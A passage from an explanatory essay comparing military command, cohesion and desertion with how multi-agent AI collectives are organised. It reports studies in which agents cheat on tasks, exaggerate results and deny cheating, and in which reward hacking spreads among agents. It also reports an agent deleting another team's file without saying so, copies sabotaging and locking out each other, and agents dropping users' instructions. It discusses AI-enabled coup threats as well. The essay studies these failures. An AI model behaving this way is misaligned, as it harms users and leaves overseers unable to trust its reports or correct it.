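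The last column gives an estimate, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work errors caused as they spread. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times because the system joined their answers without comparing them. A lead agent reduced the figure to 4.4 by checking its workers' answers before combining them. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, which is about 1.2 times as many, not 17. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the structures, error amplification had little clear effect of its own on success. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures are therefore weaker evidence for central control than they look.

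The study's most reliable finding was that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Later models solve many more of these tasks alone, so by the same rule they would have less reason to use a team for them.

These results should not be applied directly to a collective of thousands, because the largest teams had nine agents and the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens. A team sharing 4,800 tokens has few left for discussing its plan, whereas in the large runs of 2026 every additional agent had its own tokens.

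### The value of a good plan

Even with an unlimited budget, some tasks leave extra agents with little to do. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, *s* agents can finish at most this many times faster than one:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Parallel share of the work | Limit with 5 agents | Limit with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
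| 90% | 3.6 times faster | 9.9 times faster |
| 50% | 1.7 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 20% | 1.19 times faster | 1.25 times faster |

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of up to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had twenty programming tasks, some of which depended on others. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance in one experiment and let the agents choose their own and coordinate by message in the other.

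| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Agents that divided the work themselves were slower than a single agent. They overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the ones those tasks depended on were finished. They also sent more messages, spent more rounds talking without finishing anything, and sometimes used tokens to encourage each other. Their one advantage over agents with fixed assignments was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one.

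Even with a good plan, teams gained little speed on tasks that mostly had to be done in order. Teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average, but were only 1.13 times as fast.

The experiment shows that dividing work well helps, but it exaggerates the advantage of having a planner. The researchers already knew which pieces depended on which, and they didn't count the effort of making the plan. A lead agent would have to spend tokens discovering the dependencies and might get them wrong. Agents that choose their own work can also succeed, as when Anthropic's 1,000 agents claimed tasks through a shared database and proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

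### Cursor's database

Cursor later tested a system that spent a much larger share of its effort on coordination and support. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the company asked its agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor gave the job to both its old system and a redesigned one, with the same models and four-hour limit. It then graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents about this test.

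The old system failed most severely when Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work. Agents constantly ran into merge conflicts, which occur when two of them change the same part of a file and the software cannot combine the changes. Cursor stopped the run before it reached two hours.

| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Under 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
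| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old system's packages included three for SQL, the language of database queries, because planners had unknowingly duplicated each other's work.

Cursor fixed this partly by adding more coordination and support work. Planners now had to record design decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciled any that contradicted each other. A neutral agent stepped in to merge workers' changes only when they conflicted, unlike the integrator that had held up hundreds of workers in the browser project. Other agents split up files that had grown too large. Some reviewers saw a worker's whole record, while others saw only the code.

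The tail also spared the workers much pointless activity. The old run made about 68,000 commits, at roughly 70 times the new run's rate. If the new run kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits. On that estimate, conflicts per commit fell only from about one to a half or less, so most of the drop in conflicts came from the agents making far fewer commits.

After four hours, the databases from the new system answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, while those from the old system answered 11% to 77%. Every database from the new system eventually passed the whole test. With Fable 5 planning and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, doing the work, the old system eventually passed too, but with 64,305 lines of code compared with the new system's 9,908. Cursor changed many things at once, so these results are evidence for the new approach to coordination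 and support as a whole, but they don't show which parts were worth the effort.

### A large share of a small bill

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and over 90% in most. Measured in tokens, the headquarters was small. In money, it depended on the models:

| Planner | Workers | Total cost | Workers' cost | Planners' share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | $9,373 | 11% |
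| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | $411 | 69% |

Planning accounted for over two-thirds of spending in the second run, but that run cost about an eighth as much as the first and produced a database of similar quality. Its planning also cost less in dollars, about $930 against $1,190. Comparing the two runs by their tooth-to-tail ratios would have made the cheaper one look wasteful.

Lin thinks that only a few parts of a large task need the best models, such as dividing the work and settling the design. Once an expensive planner has written detailed instructions, cheap workers can follow them. But in web research, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong one. The tasks may explain the difference, since a worker searching the web has to judge each page it reads, while a planner can describe a piece of a database in advance.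 Cursor didn't try a cheap planner with expensive workers, so its results don't show that planning is always the best place to spend money.

### When a tail pays for itself

Suppose a collective has 100 agents, and each worker produces one unit of work an hour, but conflicts and mistakes ruin some of it. Agents assigned to planning and checking reduce this loss but produce nothing themselves, so the best share of agents to assign to these roles lies between the extremes.

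| Agents in the tail | Workers | Work ruined | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 units |
| 10 | 90 | 20% | 72 units |
| 30 | 70 | 5% | 66.5 units |
| 50 | 50 | 2% | 49 units |

The first ten agents in the tail add 22 units an hour. The next twenty still prevent mistakes, but they would be more useful as workers. Cursor's old system resembled the top row, while the team that checked an inventory everyone could see was closer to the bottom row. A large tail is not necessarily wasteful, because part of it may prevent errors that would destroy more work than the tail could have produced.

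Another reason for armies to keep people in the tail is that some can move to the front. In late 1944 infantry casualties in Europe exceeded the supply of replacements, so the Army called for volunteers from its supply and headquarters units and set quotas for retraining others as infantry. An AI collective can turn a reviewer into a worker in seconds by giving it a new context, so it has much less need to keep spare agents for emergencies.

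A developer can also find out by experiment how much coordination and support an AI collective needs. An army cannot repeat a campaign with a different headquarters, but a developer can repeat a task without the reviewers, then without the merging agents, and compare the cost of each finished result.

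## Cohesion, discipline and desertion

In late 1944 the US Army could retrain a clerk as an infantryman, but it also needed him to stay at the front under fire. Military sociologists use the term cohesion for what keeps soldiers at their task. *Organizational Weapons* (Kenny, 2011) defines it as keeping up a cooperative effort towards the organisation's goals, so soldiers who avoid the enemy, ignore orders or attack their officers show a loss of cohesion even if nobody deserts. AI agents do not come under fire, but a collective can fail in a similar way if its members stop early or work on something else.

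### Comrades, belief and punishment

The most influential theory of cohesion comes from the American sociologists Shils and Janowitz (1948), who studied why the German army, the Wehrmacht, fought so hard in 1944 and 1945 when it was clearly losing. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, they concluded that Nazi beliefs played only a very slight part. A soldier kept going mainly because of his primary group, the men in his company with whom he lived and fought. His ties to them also went far to explain why he surrendered.

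Kenny describes several objections. The historians Omer Bartov and Robert Rush found in the archives that these groups were very weak by the second half of 1944. Casualties had destroyed many of them, and Hitler preferred creating new divisions to refilling old ones. Front-line soldiers almost everywhere are also loyal to their comrades, so this loyalty can't easily explain why some armies hold together better than others.

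Rush thinks terror kept the Germans fighting. Officers with pistols drove squads to the front, and the authorities shot deserters and arrested their families. Estimates of how many German soldiers were executed for desertion or dishonourable behaviour range from 13,000 to 30,000. If about 20 million men served, as Kenny estimates, between one in 1,540 and one in 670 were executed. But harsh punishment has lowered morale in other armies, and the British fought the Germans with milder discipline and no obvious loss of cohesion.

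Bartov stresses belief, arguing that soldiers who had lost their own groups identified with a much larger one because Nazism had taught them to divide humanity into "us" and "them". *Psychology of “comradeship” in Hitler’s armies* (2023) reports a similar objection from the historian Thomas Kühne, that the small-group theory removes any Nazi or racist identity from its picture of the typical soldier. Even Shils and Janowitz wrote that a few zealous men in a group set an example for the weaker ones. Kenny doubts that belief explains much, since many non-German units also fought for Germany after 1944. Also, a soldier who badly wants his side to win can still leave the dangerous work to others.

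Kenny's own theory is that soldiers fight when they identify with the army as a whole, and that the army can encourage this through training, ritual and a fair sharing of risk. He quotes a conversation in which General Patton was annoyed to hear that General Ward had lost no officers that day. Patton told Ward to keep some officers at the front until a couple died, because it would be good for the enlisted men's morale.

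The Wehrmacht had close comrades, propaganda, thorough training and firing squads all at once, so its history alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Desertion in the American Civil War

The Union Army is a better test because it used little coercion and kept detailed records. *Cowards and Heroes* (Costa and Kahn, 2001) followed 31,854 of its soldiers in 303 companies and found that about 10% deserted. Of roughly 200,000 deserters army-wide, the authorities caught 80,000 and executed 147. A deserter therefore had about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being executed, so a purely selfish soldier would have deserted.

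Most companies had about 100 men from the same area, who wrote uncensored letters home about who had been brave and who had not. Costa and Kahn found that men deserted less from companies whose members had similar occupations, ages and birthplaces. After they allowed for other differences, men in a company whose occupations were one standard deviation more mixed than average had about a 25% higher risk of deserting at any given time.

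Belief and morale also mattered. Volunteers had about a 25% lower risk of deserting than draftees and paid substitutes, and men who joined in 1863 had more than twice the risk of those who joined in 1861. Desertion rose when more of a company's members died and fell when the Union was winning battles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*, Costa and Kahn found in their later book that group loyalty counted twice as much as ideology in preventing desertion. That ratio is inexact because they used crude measures of ideology, such as the year a man enlisted and his county's vote for Lincoln.

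Neighbours could punish a deserter even when the army did not. In *Shame and Ostracism* (2004), Costa and Kahn found that many Union deserters left home after the war, when they no longer faced any legal penalty.

Civil War desertion totals are uncertain. Weitz's *Desertion, Cowardice and Punishment* gives official figures of slightly over 103,000 Confederate and 200,000 Union deserters. Some estimates of the Union number are as high as 280,000. The Union paid new recruits up to $300 when a private earned $13 a month. Some men took the money, deserted and enlisted again under another name, so the records count them several times.

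The Confederate army complicates the case for close-knit companies. Kenny cites the sociologist Peter Bearman's finding that Confederate units with more internal solidarity were more likely to desert as a group. Weitz's account suggests why. State officials had promised to look after soldiers' families, but wives, daughters and sisters wrote that they were struggling. The Union offered transport towards home to any Confederate who crossed the lines and swore allegiance, and more than 30,000 did. Ties to home, which gave Union soldiers a reason to stay, increasingly gave Confederates a reason to leave. Solidarity makes a group act together, but not necessarily in the way its general wants.

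### Divided armies

Kenny writes that solidarity within small units of the US Army in Vietnam was often high while the army around them was falling apart. Between 1970 and 1972 there were 363 confirmed and 118 possible cases of soldiers attacking senior officers with explosives. Other soldiers refused to fight or deliberately avoided the enemy, which a platoon can do much more easily if its members trust each other.

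The political scientist Jason Lyall looked for a cause of desertion in how states treat the groups they recruit from. His book *Divided Armies* (2020) uses a dataset of 250 conventional wars fought by 229 belligerents between 1800 and 2011. He told EGAP's *Q&A with Members* that the dataset covers mass desertion, defection and armies' violence against their own soldiers, and that 134 research associates collected it from sources in 21 languages.

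*The Costs of Social Inequality for Military Effectiveness* (Revkin, 2022) explains the theory. Soldiers from a group that the state has mistreated have less reason to want the state to win, and there is less trust between them and soldiers from other groups. Shared mistreatment also draws members of the group together, which helps them organise a desertion or change sides. Lyall tested this theory against explanations based on army size, type of government and the use of conscripts, and found that none of those explanations was enough.

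Armies with extreme inequality had a 75% predicted probability of unfavourable losses and mass desertion. Revkin gives no figure for equal armies, so this number alone doesn't show how much difference inequality makes. Governments that persecute their soldiers' families may also run wars badly for other reasons, though Lyall compared pairs of similar cases to reduce this problem.

One of Lyall's cases is the Mahdist state in Sudan. YRIS's *Jason Lyall's "Divided Armies"* describes how ethnic divisions had caused widespread desertion in its army by the time of a second Anglo-Egyptian invasion. At Omdurman in 1898, its commanders sent their men straight at British machine guns, partly because any subtler manoeuvre would have given the men chances to desert.

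Costa and Kahn found more desertion in mixed companies, whereas Lyall attributes desertion to unequal treatment. Both could be right. Soldiers from different backgrounds may take time to trust each other in any army, and if the state persecutes some of them, they have a reason not to trust each other at all.

### What agents have instead of fear

An AI collective needs a remedy only for those problems that its agents share with soldiers.

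| Problem | What armies use against it | In AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Danger makes people want to run | Comrades, training, punishment | Probably absent |
| People tire | Rest and replacements | Absent, though a long task can fill an agent's context |
| One person's effort hardly affects the result | Belief, shame, shared risk | Agents may stop early without wanting a rest |
| Officers cannot see everyone's work | Comrades who can | Present |
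| A group follows aims of its own | Fair treatment, loyalty to the whole army | Possible |

Agents that feel no fear can still neglect their work. While building a browser, Cursor's agents drifted from the goal and declared the browser finished too early. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks sometimes did an easier version and exaggerated what they had achieved. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

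Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

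| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected number among 1,000 such runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 |

Even the lowest rate is a problem for a large collective because, as with the delays in Clausewitz's battalion, more members mean more chances for one to fail. If 100 agents each have a 0.8% chance of cheating, independently of the others, there is a 55% chance that at least one will. The rate on a real job may be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

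Soldiers in the same company can usually see who is shirking, but a developer can't reliably find out by asking an agent. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, according to Constantin's (2026) *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Threats work on agents to some extent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when given no warning, and in 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt than without one. The drop doesn't prove that the agents feared punishment, because the same prompt also defined cheating more precisely.

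Some AI agents misbehave by doing more than they were asked. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports from users. Its classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness but only 6.0% as reward hacking (cheating on the measure of success). Nobody verified the reports, and users probably notice an unwanted change more readily than a faked result. Still, an overeager agent resembles General von Steinmetz, who marched his army in front of a neighbouring one, more than it resembles a deserter.

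### How cheating spreads

Soldiers are more likely to run if the men beside them are running. Weitz points out that flight in battle often involved whole units, after one part of the line gave way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found something similar in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it, but they could submit honest work that failed or report the fault. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In a team whose shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

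Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. Civil War generals sometimes made an entire division watch a deserter's execution, hoping to deter the rest. But the rejected work may have served mainly to show Vaid's agents how to pass the test.

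Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A collective's automatic checks therefore need to be right the first time, since every agent that reads the record can learn from each mistake what it can get away with.

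Replacing agents also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Constantly replacing soldiers with strangers damages an army's cohesion, but an AI collective may improve its discipline by starting new copies that have not seen anyone cheat.

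All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The effect also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test.

### Three copies with different orders

Honest agents can also do a lot of damage if their orders conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of one model four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. With every model Anthropic used, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work.

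Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Greater ability did not always make the copies more peaceful. In some runs, a Mythos copy locked the others out before eventually giving way.

The copies had the same character and were all trying to follow instructions, but no outcome could satisfy all three sets of orders. The Marine officer in Afghanistan who received conflicting orders from three commanders knew that they conflicted, whereas each copy had only its own orders and discovered the conflict when its work began to disappear. A collective needs someone to check that its agents' orders are compatible, no matter how similar the agents are.

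In many of the truces, the copies explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, as a good subordinate would. But in several Mythos 5 runs they agreed to a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The contest was a sensible way to stop fighting, but nobody with authority over the project had chosen it.

Coherence and obedience are separate. A group is coherent if its members' actions fit together, and obedient if its members do what their superior wants.

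| | Members obey | Members disobey |
|---|---|---|
| Actions fit together | Davout's divisions at Auerstedt | Confederate units that deserted as a group |
| Actions clash | Anthropic's copies before a truce | A rout |

Tests that measure only teamwork can't distinguish the two cells in the top row. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately formed their own hierarchy in 2026, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

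Mission command assumes that subordinates will be loyal to the purpose of their orders. The captain who sent a platoon to the stone bridge may have wondered whether the lieutenant could find a ford, but not whether the lieutenant would sell the ammunition. Armies can usually assume this loyalty because officers have spent years among colleagues who would notice disloyalty. A developer deciding how far to trust an AI model has only test results, which vary from model to model. The developer could reasonably let a model that rarely cheats decide how to do work that people can undo, but if a model cheats in most runs, someone needs to check its work, however detailed its orders are.

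### Soldiers who will not fire

Disobedience can also protect people from a commander. The Union Army posted guards behind the lines to drive stragglers back, but Costa and Kahn report that the guards were often reluctant to shoot soldiers from their own army. A general who wants to arrest a parliament has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because he must find enough soldiers willing to do it and persuade the rest not to interfere.

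Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check on power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. If machines replaced them and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without winning anyone over. A coup may succeed with only a few battalions if the others stay out of it, so the danger could become serious before an army was fully automated. Shulman had earlier described a similar risk in armies of copied minds.

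Davidson and his co-authors assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and autonomous weapons that can fully replace soldiers. One objection is that no careful army would buy weapons loyal to a single person. They agree that such systems would face close scrutiny, but expect competition with rival powers to encourage haste. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief would have a respectable reason to demand obedience.

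Another reply is that human refusal was never very reliable. Kühne (2010) describes a German officer, Nöll, who received an order to carry out shootings. He knew that this was not the army's job and that military law let him refuse a criminal order. He was evasive at first, then obeyed. The Wehrmacht's record shows that a government can get soldiers to do terrible things. But a commander still has to allow for hesitation like Nöll's, which a machine built only to obey would not show.

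Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to follow the law and sometimes refuse an order even when a leader insists it is legal. They admit this is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities themselves may disagree about what the law requires, and a leader could use AI to prepare a persuasive justification. People may also be reluctant to let weapons make these judgements. The AI could also refuse a lawful order by mistake, which could get people killed in a war.

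Training agents never to disobey would therefore remove a useful kind of refusal along with the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, declined to satisfy the faulty test and reported the fault. Open refusal like this leaves a person able to correct the agent, whereas an agent that cheats conceals its disobedience or passes it off as success.

Copies of one model that receive the same order will tend to reach the same decision, so a commander might face a unanimous refusal or none at all. Among 10,000 soldiers, by contrast, some will refuse an order to fire on a crowd even if most obey, and others may follow their example. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Different models would be harder to coordinate in battle, but a leader who gave an illegal order would need all of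 them to comply.

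## Attacks on command

An enemy may find it easier to attack whatever directs a force than to fight the force itself. At Auerstedt, the Prussian commander fell mortally wounded and the king took over. The Prussians then gave up the battle with fourteen infantry battalions that had not yet fought. An attacker who could cause such a collapse on purpose would not have to fight those battalions. A government that buys military AI from several providers makes it harder for an enemy to disable all of it at once.

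The most obvious way to attack command is to kill leaders. An attacker can also cut the links between headquarters and the troops, as German bombing cut French telephone cables at Sedan, or feed a headquarters false reports. A third option is to overload the headquarters. If it can handle 60 reports an hour and receives 50, it keeps up, but if an enemy adds 20 false alarms an hour, the backlog grows by 10 reports every hour.

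### Warden's rings

John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, turned this idea into a way of choosing targets. His 1995 article *The Enemy as a System* describes a country as five concentric rings. War on the Rocks lists them from the centre outwards as leadership, organic essentials (such as electricity and fuel), infrastructure, population and fielded forces. Warden thought leadership mattered most. If planners could not attack the leaders directly, he thought they should choose targets in the other rings for their effect on the leaders' minds.

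He also wanted to strike many targets at nearly the same time. If the defenders can repair five sites a day, hitting five a day never puts more than about five out of action at once, but hitting 50 on the first night leaves 45 still out of action a day later. He thought enough simultaneous damage would paralyse the country before its army had lost a battle.

Warden's plan became the basis of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, swore with delight in response to the plan, according to meeting notes quoted in an essay published by U.S. Space Command.

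The Soviet version, radio-electronic combat, combined jamming with artillery and air strikes on headquarters and radio stations. Chinese military writers describe modern war as a confrontation between whole systems of sensors, weapons, command posts and networks. They want to paralyse the opponent's system by breaking its most important parts and the links between them. Both doctrines mostly target forces in the field, whereas Warden's innermost ring was a country's leadership.

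### Pape's objection

In *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Pape (1996) analysed more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing works when it defeats the enemy's military strategy, not when it hits leaders, civilians or the economy. In *The True Worth of Air Power*, Pape (2004) reviewed six American attempts to win by attacking an enemy's leadership and judged that all had failed or backfired.

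| Campaign | Targets | Result, according to Pape |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1986 | Muammar Gaddafi's tent | Killed his young daughter, and probably led to the Pan Am bombing that killed 270 people |
| Iraq, 1991 | 235 strategic targets in and near Baghdad | Saddam Hussein survived and kept control |
| Iraq, 1998 | About 100 leadership and other targets | The same |
| Serbia, 1999 | 51 targets in and near Belgrade | Serbian forces killed thousands of Kosovars and expelled almost a million |
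| Afghanistan, 2001 | Mullah Omar and other Taliban leaders | Weeks of strikes failed to kill them |
| Iraq, 2003 | Hundreds of targets | Saddam survived until ground troops caught him in December |

Pape argues that more accurate bombs do not solve the problem. An accurate bomb is useless if nobody knows where the leader is, and there are so few leadership targets that an air force could destroy them with less accurate bombs anyway. Even a successful strike may not have the desired political effect, because nobody can reliably predict what a government will do after losing its leader.

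Pape thinks air power won the 1991 Gulf War by attacking Iraq's army in Kuwait, not its leaders in Baghdad. F-117 stealth aircraft dropped 42 bombs on presidential sites in the capital without killing Saddam. By Pape's figures, air raids killed at least 30,000 Iraqi soldiers in the field and persuaded another 100,000 to desert. Iraq's mobile reserves could not gather to block the coalition's ground forces, which advanced almost twice as fast as expected. An army has to concentrate to stop a ground attack, but doing so makes it an easy target for aircraft.

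Critics writing in War on the Rocks think Pape undervalues strategic bombing, but even they do not claim that it was decisive in 1991. Pape, however, sets a demanding test: whether attacks on leaders can win a war by themselves. In Bosnia in 1995, American aircraft bombed battlefield command posts, troops and supply bridges while 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim soldiers attacked an army of 50,000. The Bosnian Serbs soon agreed to negotiate. Nobody can separate the effect of hitting the command posts from that of the other attacks, but disrupting command is probably worth much more when another force is ready to exploit the confusion.

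### Iran without its commanders

Iranian officers drew a different lesson from some of the same wars. According to an analysis cited by the Soufan Center (2026), they saw that strikes on highly centralised regimes could turn a war in America's favour within weeks. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) recounts that the Iraqi army collapsed about 26 days into the 2003 invasion, and that the Iranians blamed its dependence on Baghdad. This is consistent with Pape. The bombing missed Saddam, but his army was used to waiting for his orders and fought badly without them, and American ground troops were there to take advantage.

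To withstand attacks on its command, Iran divided the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects its political system, into 31 provincial commands. Each has its own intelligence service, supplies, missiles and drones, and the authority to act on instructions issued in advance. Senior posts also have several successors named beforehand. Iran calls this "mosaic defence". General Mohammad Ali Jafari oversaw the design in 2005, and the reorganisation began around 2007.

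Dispersed command did not help Iran much at first. In June 2025 Israel set out to kill Iran's main commanders within 48 hours. Iran still fired several hundred ballistic missiles and over 1,000 drones in twelve days. But Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) reports that Iran's attacks became less coordinated and less effective, both because commanders had been killed and because missile launchers had been destroyed.

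The second, much harder test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The National (2026) reported that on the first day they killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. The provincial commands kept launching missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states. Four months later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the regime had survived under Khamenei's son and a younger, more hard-line leadership. The attackers had removed nearly all of Iran's top leaders, but they probably liked the new government less. Pape said nobody could forecast this kind of result.

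For Iran, this durability came with a loss of control. Mohan cites analysts who saw coordinated salvos give way to sporadic launches. Some strikes reportedly landed in Turkey and Oman, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed units that the government could not reach. He may have been right, but he also had good reason to deny that anyone had ordered embarrassing attacks. If he was right, the units' independence would also have made it hard to stop them once Tehran wanted a ceasefire.

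The strikes also had less political effect than Iran wanted. Ten days into the war, Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) found no evidence that the strikes were splitting the Gulf states or pushing them towards neutrality. An army that can keep firing without its leaders may still fail to achieve its government's political aims.

Comparing the two wars overstates the benefit of decentralisation, because the 31 commands existed in both. Israel surprised Iran in 2025, whereas the American build-up in early 2026 gave Iran time to prepare and issue instructions. The provincial commands also depended on a limited stock of missiles. Mohan thinks attacking missile factories and stores would have done more damage than targeting commanders, because even an independent unit is harmless with nothing to fire.

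### Why American services delegated again

The US Air Force and Navy expect China or Russia to attack US command in a war. *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2025) explains how this expectation led both services, which had become very centralised, to adopt mission command.

The Air Force traced its preference for central control to the Battle of Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943. Each air unit answered to the ground commander it supported, and the Americans lost badly, partly because they used their aircraft poorly. By 1991, one commander directed the whole air campaign against Iraq. An air commander's headquarters, called the air operations center, issues an air tasking order that lists in detail which aircraft are to go where and do what. By 1995, communications were good enough for a commander to direct individual aircraft over Bosnia.

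This arrangement is vulnerable because the center is a fixed building within range of enemy missiles. If it were destroyed or lost its links, the whole air force in the region could stop working. The enemies America fought in Iraq and Afghanistan could not interfere with its networks, so the problem stayed hidden. In 2021 the Air Force changed its basic doctrine to let lower headquarters and airborne control aircraft plan and coordinate operations when they lose contact with the center.

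The US Air Force was also spreading its aircraft out. In one programme, four F-22 fighters fly to a distant base with a single transport plane carrying mechanics, fuel and equipment, and aim to be ready for combat within 24 hours. An enemy has to find many small groups instead of one large base, but each group is more likely to be cut off.

The Navy adopted mission command in 2020 for similar reasons, and also because radio transmissions reveal a ship's position. A captain may have to switch off the network before any enemy cuts it, and delegation protects the force from the effects of that silence.

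Both services still need central coordination for some tasks. Bombers rely on tankers, radar aircraft and escorts from other bases, and a wing commander who has only a few of these cannot organise a large raid alone. Every pilot also has to know when and where to meet the tanker, and a statement of purpose does not include these details.

Missile battles at sea are another example. Suppose an enemy fleet can shoot down ten missiles at once, and four American ships can each fire eight. The enemy stops all 32 if each captain fires at a different time, but 22 get through if the missiles arrive together. Kikuchi cites the naval writer Dmitry Filipoff, who wants higher commanders to decide when to fire because captains acting on their own could waste the salvo. A distant headquarters may also know more than a captain does about an enemy over the horizon, which removes one of the usual arguments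 for delegation.

The services have looked for ways to coordinate without relying on one building. In one proposal for the Navy, the ship closest to the target chooses the direction and time of the attack, and the others follow. In a proposal for the Air Force by Frederick Coleman, an Air Force officer, several headquarters share the plan over a network, and units that lose contact follow the latest version they have until the link returns. Coleman thinks a complete and lasting loss of communications is very unlikely. If he is right, the services mostly need to survive interruptions, which is easier than fighting a war without central command.

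### What an AI collective can lose

Agents can lose their lead agent without an enemy attack, for instance when a machine crashes. The harm depends on the collective's structure. Nobody has compared the main structures by removing parts of large collectives, so the following comparison is based on how each structure works.

| Structure | Most damaging single loss | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
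| Single lead agent | The lead | New assignments and decisions | Tasks the workers already have |
| Tree of leads | The top lead | Decisions that affect several branches | Work within each branch |
| Shared database | The database | Claiming tasks and finding others' results | Work already in private copies |
| Equal peers | Any one agent | That agent's work | Nearly everything else |

A command tree withstands the accidental loss of a lead well. A tree with 10,000 workers and ten subordinates per lead has 1,111 leads. Losing one at random cuts off 36 workers on average, because most leads are near the bottom. An attacker would choose the top lead instead. The ten branches of 1,000 workers below it could carry on, much as Iran's provinces did, but they would slowly lose coordination with one another.

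A group of equal agents is the hardest kind to disable, but also the hardest for its owner to redirect or stop. Cursor's group of equals worked badly even when nobody was attacking it. By using such a group, a developer whose agents face no enemy would give up a lot of control for protection it may not need, so it could reasonably prefer a lead agent it can replace.

Replacing a lead agent is much easier than replacing a general. A developer can start another copy with the same training and judgement in seconds. But the new copy has only the information about the job that the old one saved. If the old lead saved its plan once an hour, up to an hour of decisions is lost, and workers may be following orders that the new lead has no record of. A collective that records assignments and results in a shared database loses less, provided the database survives.

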